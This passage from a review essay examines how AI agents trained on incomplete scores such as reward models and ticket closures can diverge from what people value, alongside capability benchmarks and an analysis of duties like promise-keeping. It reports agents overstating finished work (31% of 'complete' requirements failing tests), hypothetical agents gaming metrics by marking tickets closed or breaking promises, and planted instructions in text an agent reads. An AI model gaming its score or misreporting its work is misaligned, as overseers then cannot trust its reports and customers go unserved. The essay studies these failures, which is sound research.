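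The nearest equivalent for AI is to leave a score out of training and rely on what the model already does. A language model has usually learned from a great deal of careful human work before anyone trains it on ticket closures, so it may start with habits worth protecting. Another of their proposals, which carries over more directly, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A bank could likewise train one agent hard on card deliveries and use a different one, with little or no such training, for disputed debts.

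### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The agent in the worked example runs out of budget, but a measure can also diverge from its goal in other ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. A company that tests ten versions of an agent and keeps the top scorer is partly selecting for luck. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, a version that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average. This is harmless, because higher-scoring agents are still better on average.

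*Extremal* effects appear when the measure leaves its usual range. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so in a severe storm the reading no longer tracks the damage as it usually does. The worked example fits this type best, because more speed added value only until there was no effort to spare, and then reduced it.

In *causal* effects, acting on a measurement changes the thing being measured. For example, someone might build many windmills at a site because the wind there is strong, and the windmills then slow the wind.

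*Adversarial* effects involve other people with their own aims. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

The remedies also differ. A longer test reduces the role of luck, but a more accurate count of dead cobras would not stop people from breeding them for the bounty.

### When maximising a proxy does no harm

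In the worked example, whether training on speed leaves the company worse off depends on where the agent started. If it started at (2, 2), with a value of 2.83, then finishing at (10, 0), with a value of 3.16, is an improvement. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point with a similar example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He also objects to the second theorem's conditions because they rule out any measure of value with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

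Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that something the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy completely will leave people worse off than they are now. In the worked example, the best state without any care is worth 3.16, so an agent that starts with equal amounts of speed and care meets the condition if it has more than 2.5 units of each.

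A weaker condition, "Minimal Balance", requires only that the best feasible state include some of what the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach the best state, but the result may still be better than doing nothing, as it is when the starting state is (2, 2). Neither condition can be used to predict how long the decline will take.

A company can also protect itself by requiring a minimum amount of care. If its software blocks a reply until the agent has spent at least 1 unit on care, training stops at (9, 1), with a value of 4.00.

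Speed and care may also be hard to separate. The theorem assumes that the agent can trade them freely, but careless answers bring customers back. Suppose every 4 units of speed need at least 1 unit of care, or the tickets reopen. The agent then scores highest with 8 units of speed and 2 of care, which is worth 4.24. Many things people value are linked like this, and getting one without the other takes some ingenuity. A more capable agent might find a way, for example by making it harder to reopen a ticket.

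But a more capable agent can also do more with the same resources. With 12 units of effort instead of 10, an agent that spent everything on speed would produce a value of 3.46, the same as the company had at the start. A 20% gain in productivity is therefore enough to cancel the loss in the original example. With 20 units, the agent would produce 4.47. This assumes that extra speed can make up for a lack of care, which people who hold the obligation view would deny in the case of a broken promise.

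*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a less reassuring result in a different model. A proxy that conveys limited information about the true goal can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Together with the worked example, this means greater capability could make an incomplete score safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the agent uses that capability to produce more or to find harmful shortcuts.

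Adding the missing attributes to the score may not be enough either. Suppose the company scores 2 × speed + care. Each unit of effort on speed adds twice as much to the score as a unit on care, so the agent still ends at (10, 0). If the score is 2√speed + √care, the agent ends at (8, 2), with a value of 4.24. Both scores give speed double weight, but the second has diminishing returns, which prevent the worst result, where care gets no effort.

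Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove more generally that a proxy can include everything people care about and still lead to a bad outcome. For any state where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, however bad that state is, some such proxy will lead there. They give the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely. They note that the proof shows harmful proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

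The most practical remedy that Neth considers is to train on the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. People don't have to measure value exactly to do this, but they have to notice when it falls. A company that waits 12 months to see which customers stay may not notice until long after value has started to fall.

### Is harm the normal result?

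Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that continuing to optimise a general-purpose AI will, by default, plausibly make things worse. There will always be some discrepancy between what the training favours and what the developers intended, because developers can't write down exactly what they want and training doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies what they did write down.

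A score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If exceptional quality is more common than enormous errors, the very highest scores mostly reflect quality, and it makes sense to keep selecting for them. As enormous errors become more common by comparison, selecting for higher scores becomes useless and then harmful. Mathematicians recently proved this for particular families of probability distributions.

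Maier and colleagues expect the harmful case to apply to AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that nobody scored. But having many unscored dimensions isn't enough to make this likely, since many small, unrelated errors mostly cancel out and enormous totals would be rare. Their conclusion holds only if there are at least a few ways to score extremely well while doing extremely badly. Cheating may provide them, for example if an agent discovers that it can mark every ticket as closed, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

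They also argue that nobody can know the distribution of errors in advance. If so, nobody can know that the harmful case is the usual one. The uncertainty still supports their recommendation to limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. That could be sensible even if harm is fairly unlikely, as long as the harm would be hard to reverse.

### Health costs in place of health needs

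A proxy can do harm even when nobody tries to game it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and partly for that reason the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The predictions therefore understated Black patients' need.

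The study used the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. At the score where the software automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those selected from about 18% to 47%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

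The harm came from selecting people by a measure whose errors consistently went against one group, and collecting more records of the same kind would not have fixed it. This case isn't an example of the theorem, because no agent was cutting back on one thing to get more of another.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, using information that was already available. Changing the target in this way reduced the bias by 84%.

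### Reward models under pressure

For language models, the classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examines how true quality changes as a system gets better at scoring well on a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on about 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

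They used both reinforcement learning and "best-of-n" sampling, in which the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 about 3.2. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

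Ordinary random errors alone shouldn't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Either the errors were unusual or some other Goodhart effect was involved. Larger proxy models and more data raised the peak gold score. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a reward model more, although the comparison covered only two sizes, both very small by today's standards.

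Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in these methods too when GPT-4 judged the answers. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

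Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely push when they have a given amount of preference data. They derived a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the limit on how far the system may move from its starting point (K corresponds to d²). Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Data also becomes less useful very quickly. By this law, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

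The test of the law used up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M did almost as well as √log M, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the general slowdown.

These experiments partly answer Maier and colleagues, who hold that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The decline followed regular patterns that developers could use to set a limit. But all three groups had another model as the judge and could check its judgments as often as they liked. A company training a support agent would need people for that, which would cost far more.

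## The view that these failures reflect limited capability and will pass

People who hold the capability view think AI does badly at long, valuable work mainly because the work is hard, though training on incomplete scores can also do damage. Long projects come with vague instructions, missing files and plans that change halfway through, and a weak worker will do badly at them whether or not anyone can grade the result. If they are right, the failures should fade as models improve.

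### Failures on work that a program can grade

AI often does poorly even on tasks whose results can be checked, which suggests that the lack of a check isn't the main problem. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had already completed. A task qualified only if its result could be checked against a reference or a clear rubric. Designing a role-playing game wouldn't qualify, but reproducing an existing one would, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Scripts grade most of the tasks, and an AI judge grades the rest by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

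On the 38 hardest public tasks, the agents tested in June 2026 earned a full pass less than 1% of the time on average, and none passed more than one task. This is partly because Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, and they describe this tier as work that most agents fail completely. But even the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-5.5, passed only 24% of the whole public set, though it had passed 82% of Terminal-Bench, an established set of command-line tasks.

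Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of another agent's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. As a newcomer to the job might, the agents often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would use.

AI also makes mistakes on very easy questions with definite answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. (An AI judge assigned the causes, and a second judge chose the same cause 84% of the time.) Longer reasoning barely helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistent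 success on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 98%, but on vision questions it rose only from 67% to 70%.

In an earlier test, reported in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 visual problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Grading required only checking whether each answer exactly matched the correct one.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their results don't show how common such mistakes are. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, compared with about 91% for individual people on the original version of each question.

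These results show that AI can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the work can be checked. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI gets good at what developers check, because a task can be checkable without anyone having checked it during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that models did better in fields close to programming partly because they had more practice there in training. They also expect faster progress in any field that acquires a good automated test, which is close to what Wei's law predicts.

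### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
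| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would raise the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. A very low score on long tasks therefore doesn't show that a model lacks anything fundamental, and the score may rise quickly.

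The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated, equally likely at every step and never repaired. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right when asked four versions of a question four times each. Their top five models averaged 96.9% on a single try, so if mistakes were unrelated, the chance of getting all 16 right would be about 60%. The estimates averaged 85.8%. Each model's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, which it tended to get wrong every time, so more of the sets of 16 answers had no mistakes.

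Programming assignments depart from the formula in a less encouraging way. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies where 26 colleagues and various records each held part of what the agent needed to know. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Most assignments probably contained at least one part that the models nearly always failed. Unrelated errors could produce a similar gap, since an agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of six requirements would meet all six about 6% of the time. But when two of the models received the full requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests and completed no more assignments. If the errors were unrelated, a rise from 63% to 79% would have increased the chance of meeting all six requirements from 6% to 24%.

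The agents in Xuan's experiment also reported requirements as complete, but 31% of those requirements failed their tests. This resembles the overselling that Greenblatt describes, although here the evaluators, unlike the agents, could easily check the work because they had access to the private tests.

### Why agents lose their way

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, used a benchmark called HORIZON to study what goes wrong as tasks get longer. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, since counting an agent's actual actions would make an easy task look long whenever the agent floundered. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

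Success held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply, at a different task length in each setting. With a constant error rate, success would fall fastest at the start. The pattern suggests that agents make more mistakes per step as a task goes on, so longer tasks are harder than the simple formula implies.

Planning errors and forgetting caused a large share of the failures. In one example, an agent shopping online filtered the results for new products but later put a refurbished one in the cart. The instruction to buy new was still in the text available to the model, but the model no longer acted on it. An agent that forgets such an instruction could forget a refund date in the same way, even if no score had rewarded it for forgetting.

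An AI judge assigned these causes too. Two experts who labelled 40 of the failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61, well below the 0.8 that Gupta and colleagues treat as grounds for confidence, so the exact shares are uncertain. Wang and colleagues also doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, and call for better planning and memory methods. This fits the capability view if "capability" includes the software around a model. Their main results cover GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are far behind today's best models.

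### The growing length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress on long work. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates each model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

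Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. If steps took equal time and errors were unrelated, the error rate per step would have to fall by about 90% a year to produce that growth.

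Some doublings of the time horizon represent more progress than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive but doesn't undermine the recent part, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

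The best models can also manage a whole day of office work, at least in simulation. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) contains 56 nine-hour workdays in simulated companies, each with 15 colleagues, a handbook and a stream of new requests. A program checks the results, and a day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

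A modest difference in reliability could look this large because it compounds across duties. If each day had 20 duties, an agent that met each one 98% of the time would meet all 20 on 67% of days, and an agent that met each one 92% of the time would do so on 19%. The weaker models may therefore be closer to success than they appear from their scores.

### Rising scores from human judges

The capability view would be much less interesting if AI improved only at work that programs grade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents with human judges. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, including animations, floor plans and web games. The projects had taken about 29 hours on average. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would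 accept each result as at least as good as the professional's. They judged each result as a whole because detailed rubrics were often inadequate.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total price. The lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew (2025) that "things could look very different in five years". About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Results also improved after a poor start in Project Vend, where Anthropic has Claude run a small shop.

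This is the best evidence for the capability view, because nobody could write a program to award these scores. About 18% of the early agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One kind of failure was a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Although people judged the work, the agents often failed for reasons that didn't depend on taste.

The scores may be less reliable than they appear. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but almost every project failed, and two people who each approved a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement matters more when 41% of projects pass, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the submissions became more complex. Still, the improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% is far too large for disagreement between evaluators to explain.

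### What a rising average can hide

The number of unscored failures can rise along with the score even if the agent gets no more careless. Suppose a bank scores its support agent only on how many conversations it resolves. The agent resolves 400 of every 1,000, makes a promise in a tenth of those, and breaks half of its promises, which leaves 20 customers with a broken promise. If a new model resolves 800 and makes and breaks promises at the same rates, the score will double, but the number of customers with a broken promise will also double, to 40.

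The Remote Labor Index provides little evidence about long-run outcomes or obligations to people. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, as well as work that can't be evaluated right away, such as improving a website's position in search results. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each submission, which is long enough to notice an ugly floor plan but not to learn whether anyone enjoys living in the house.

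Progress is also uneven across the things people do measure. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on ORGWorld but only ninth of the 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*. If a model can lag this much on tasks with definite answers, a lag in promise-keeping wouldn't by itself show that the lack of a check caused it. But the unevenness gives little reason to assume that promise-keeping will improve along with other abilities.

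A further difficulty for the capability view is that longer work is usually harder to check. A programmer can test a ten-line program in seconds, but a year-long software project involves hundreds of choices whose effects on later maintenance may take years to appear. Gupta and Chandwani (2026) argue in *LH-Bench* that a simple pass or fail doesn't suit long business tasks, which produce several intermediate pieces of work and have to meet subjective requirements. When an agent fails at such a task, the cause could be either the task's length or the lack of a check.

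The two causes may reinforce each other, because agents often complete long tasks by noticing and fixing their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. If failed tests or error messages let it fix nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. If nothing reveals the errors, it succeeds only 37% of the time. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, and on a one-step task the feedback would only raise its success rate from 99% to 99.9%. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to verify and correct their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

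METR's update also contains evidence that task length isn't the whole problem. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes much less than a week, yet models can complete software tasks that take people a week. A defender of the capability view can reply that judgment is one more ability that lags, as vision does. That may be correct, but if every shortfall counts as a lagging ability, no failure could count against the view.

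### Separating length from checking

Researchers could separate the two causes by varying them independently. For a bank, the tasks might look like this:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Read the total on a photographed receipt | Choose the better of two replies to a bereaved customer |
| **Long** | Reconcile a year of accounts | Plan how a family should repay its debts over five years |

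If length is the main cause, agents should do worse on long tasks, and it should make little difference whether the tasks are easy to check. If the lack of a check is the main cause, they should do worse on hard-to-check tasks at either length. If checks matter mainly because they help agents repair mistakes, the gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks should be small for short tasks and much larger for long ones.

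As in the test of the checkability view, the tasks in each row would have to match in length and difficulty. Specialists would grade the hard-to-check work without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it. Grades for each stage of a long task, like those in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), would show whether agents began badly or went wrong later. Researchers could also keep the work fixed and vary only the grading, as METR has done in comparing automated tests with human review.

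Researchers would have to repeat the tests on several generations of models to learn whether the failures will pass. If the capability view is right, the gap between the columns will shrink as models improve, even if nobody trains them on the hard-to-check tasks. If the gap stayed the same or grew while agents handled longer and longer checkable tasks, waiting for better models would be a poor plan.

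The Remote Labor Index could supply some of this evidence with fairly little effort. In 2025, evaluators recorded poor quality in 46% of submissions. They also recorded which submissions were corrupted or incomplete. The same breakdown for Claude Fable 5.2 would show whether the remaining failures are still mostly corrupted or incomplete submissions, which better models should fix, or complete work that a client would reject for reasons that are hard to write down.

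## The view that obligations to people cannot be reduced to scores

A bank could have a very capable support agent and a complete log of its promises to customers, and still wrong them by letting the agent break those promises whenever doing so would please more people. On the obligation view, the mistake is trading a promise for greater overall satisfaction, so measuring the duty better and giving it more weight won't fully solve the problem.

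### What the bank owes Ana

Suppose the agent promises a customer, Ana, that a member of staff will phone her at three on Friday about a payment she disputes. At that time, only one employee is free, and three other customers are waiting with quick questions. Phoning Ana would raise her satisfaction by 5 points. Answering the others instead would raise theirs by 3 points each and lower Ana's by 2. Breaking the promise therefore adds 7 points to total satisfaction and keeping it adds 5, so an agent trained to maximise the total will leave Ana waiting.

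The bank owes the call to Ana in particular, so only she can release it from the promise, perhaps by saying Monday would suit her just as well. The other customers' gain doesn't make up for the broken promise, because none of it goes to her.

An obligation can still give way. If a thief were emptying another customer's account at three on Friday, most people would want the employee to deal with that first. But the bank would then owe Ana an explanation and a new appointment. An agent that only picks the option with the higher total score is left with no such obligation to anyone.

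One reply is that the numbers leave out trust. If customers learn that the bank's promises are worthless, they will all be less satisfied, so a complete total would be higher if the agent phoned Ana. That is often true, but it makes the duty depend on people finding out. Suppose the agent promises Ana not to tell her brother about her debts, then tells him. He quietly pays one off, and she never learns why. Both may be more satisfied than before, but the bank has betrayed her confidence.

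### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

The simplest fix is to subtract points for every broken promise. With a penalty of 10, the agent will phone Ana when three other customers are waiting, but not when six are. If total satisfaction can never change by more than 1,000 points, a penalty of 1,001 ensures that no gain in satisfaction outweighs a broken promise. But the agent would still break its promise to Ana to keep two other promises, and she could object to that too. It would also avoid making promises, since even a 1% risk of breaking one would lower its expected score by about 10 points.

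Logicians who study duties can rank outcomes without adding anything up. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), outcome w₁ is at least as good as outcome w₂ when

V(w₁) ⊆ V(w₂)

where V(w) is the set of obligations that go unmet in w. Breaking a promise to Ana is better than breaking promises to both Ana and Ben, because the second set of breaches contains the first. But breaking a promise to Ana is neither better than, worse than nor equal to breaking promises to Ben and Carla, since neither set contains the other. No single score can reproduce this ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People can therefore state duties exactly without putting them on one scale. The drawback is that the ranking gives no guidance to a bank that must disappoint either one customer or two hundred different ones.

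Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more broadly against scoring by preference. People sometimes hold values that they can't or won't measure against each other, and a reward that depends only on the current situation can't express wishes about how events unfold over time. For example, if an agent makes a promise on Monday, what it should do on Friday depends on what it said then. They would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in them has agreed on.

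Ratings may already contain some of these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that raters comparing two replies often judge which is the better reply of its kind rather than which they would like to receive. A rater who marks down a broken promise would then be applying a duty, and a reward model could learn to do the same. But the model would still turn that judgment into a number, so a reply that broke a promise could score higher than one that kept it if it were charming enough.

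### Contracts that leave things out

Economists and lawyers have long studied agreements that can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to an employment contract. An ideal contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee every situation, writing them all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Even a contract for "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The paper concludes that incomplete rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons.

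People manage with incomplete contracts partly because they want to go on dealing with each other. Economists call an agreement that rests on this a relational contract. In a simple version, someone who breaks a promise gains b once, but risks losing a relationship worth v a month. A purely self-interested person keeps the promise if

b ≤ q × γv / (1 − γ)

where q is the chance that the other side finds out and leaves, and γ discounts each later month. With v at 10 and γ at 0.9, the future relationship is worth 90. Someone who is sure to be caught will keep the promise unless breaking it gains more than 90, but if the chance is only 10%, a gain of 10 is enough. This is one reason why confidentiality is so fragile.

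Legal scholars use "relational contract" more broadly, to include duties that come from law, custom and the relationship itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate these implied terms with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that other people would blame them for breaking it. A fixed rule against disturbing things wouldn't solve this, because the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients need urgently.

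Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can predict what a community would judge wrongful. They argue that the norms behind these judgments arise from how a group behaves and "will not be reducible to preferences". But they also suggest building AI that assigns a loss to actions it expects people to condemn, and a loss is a kind of score. Their argument supports looking beyond individual preferences to determine what a duty requires, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that no score can represent the duty. The vase example is also consistent with the capability view, since a robot that understood people better might infer the implied term for itself.

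### The duties of an agent

The law sets out in detail what people owe those they act for. Lawyers, brokers and other agents have fiduciary duties, which require them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, assess AI agents against four of these duties in American law.

| Duty | What the law expects | What prevents AI agents from meeting it, according to Cheong and colleagues |
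|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act solely for the client | The provider's interests enter through training and hidden instructions, and outsiders can plant instructions in text the agent reads |
| Disclosure | Tell the client what they would want to know | The agent can't reliably report what it has done, how sure it is or what a task will cost |
| Care | Be as competent as a reasonable agent in that role | Results vary between attempts, and no profession has set a standard |
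| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | The agent misses some instructions, obeys some harmful ones and can't verify who is giving them |

Many of these problems are limits of capability. For example, Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the same model can use up to 30 times as much text on one attempt at a coding task as on another, so it can't give the client a price in advance. Better models may forecast costs and follow instructions more reliably, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures may look different within a year. They also seem to expect too much of the duty to disclose. They object that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, but they describe the duty as covering facts the client would want, and human agents can't fully observe their own thinking either.

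Their argument about loyalty is harder to answer by building better models. A provider that earns money from advertisers can train an agent to favour them, and a more capable agent may favour them more skilfully. The user usually can't see the instructions that shape the agent's behaviour. Yet complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous too, because the agent would ignore the provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to.

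Cheong and colleagues also argue that liability can't deter an AI agent, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. In the inequality above, the agent has no v, but it also has no b, since it can't keep a commission. Its behavior depends on its training, and the firm that trains or deploys it does have something to lose.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines agency law with the economics of delegation. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may do to make a profit, when it must ask for permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. With human agents, clients use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control this discretion. Kolt argues that these might not work on AI agents, which make huge numbers of decisions very quickly and in ways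 people can't interpret. He calls for new technical and legal systems to make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable. His concern about monitoring is close to the checkability view, since a client can't enforce a duty without knowing it was breached.

### Which human expectations carry over

Duties also vary with the relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, give the example of a lonely, depressed person who confides in a chatbot, which replies that it can't discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere for help. This reply might be appropriate from a mathematics tutor but would seem badly wrong from a mental health app, so a grader would have to know the chatbot's role to judge it.

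Earp and colleagues describe relationships by how much care, fair exchange, authority, and sex or romance people expect in them. Reinecke, Earp, and three colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans expect a great deal of care between siblings but little exchange or authority. Such ratings were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how severely other people would judge particular acts. Researchers can therefore measure what people expect of a relationship, which counts against any claim that relational duties cannot be measured. However, these results concern relationships between people, and the 2025 paper is a proposal to run similar studies with AI.

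Some expectations clearly don't carry over from human relationships to AI. Earp and colleagues assume that an AI system has no welfare needs, so its user has none to meet in return. The system's apparent care also depends on a company that can change it or switch it off. They contrast this company with parents who have to let a nanny go. The parents will normally prepare the child for the change because they care about the child, but an AI provider has no such built-in concern for its users.

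Early experiments also suggest that people apply different rules to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people judge machines by different norms when the machines decide how to split resources, but don't object to machines enforcing norms. An AI service agent's small talk about the flu season backfired in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), a series of experiments with about 410 participants each. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that users of AI companions are unsure whether loyalty applies at all.

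People seem to expect an agent to stay within its authority. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, describes "delegation regret", in which users are unhappy because the agent did something they hadn't authorised, not because it did the work badly. A score for the quality of the finished work would not reflect this complaint.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) write in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that relational obligations "are not preferences". In their account, a preference is what a user would choose if asked, whereas an obligation, unlike a promise, can arise from a system's design without anyone choosing it. If a company gives a chatbot a memory and a consistent personality so that people grow attached to it, the company in their view acquires duties to those people, such as warning them before it changes the personality.

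Pasandi and Pasandi's best argument is that preference training compares single replies, while attachment grows over months. But this is a fault in what raters see, and a developer could ask them to judge whole relationships instead. Pasandi and Pasandi themselves propose scoring products against a rubric before release. Their argument shows that the usual ratings leave out these duties, but it doesn't rule out a score that includes them.

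### Judging, counting and forbidding

Courts regularly judge loyalty and care by comparing what a broker or doctor did with what a reasonable person in that role would have done. Cheong and colleagues point out that licensing exams, professional codes, past rulings and insurers' prices help maintain this standard. Assessing an obligation is therefore possible, but it is slow and often starts only when someone complains.

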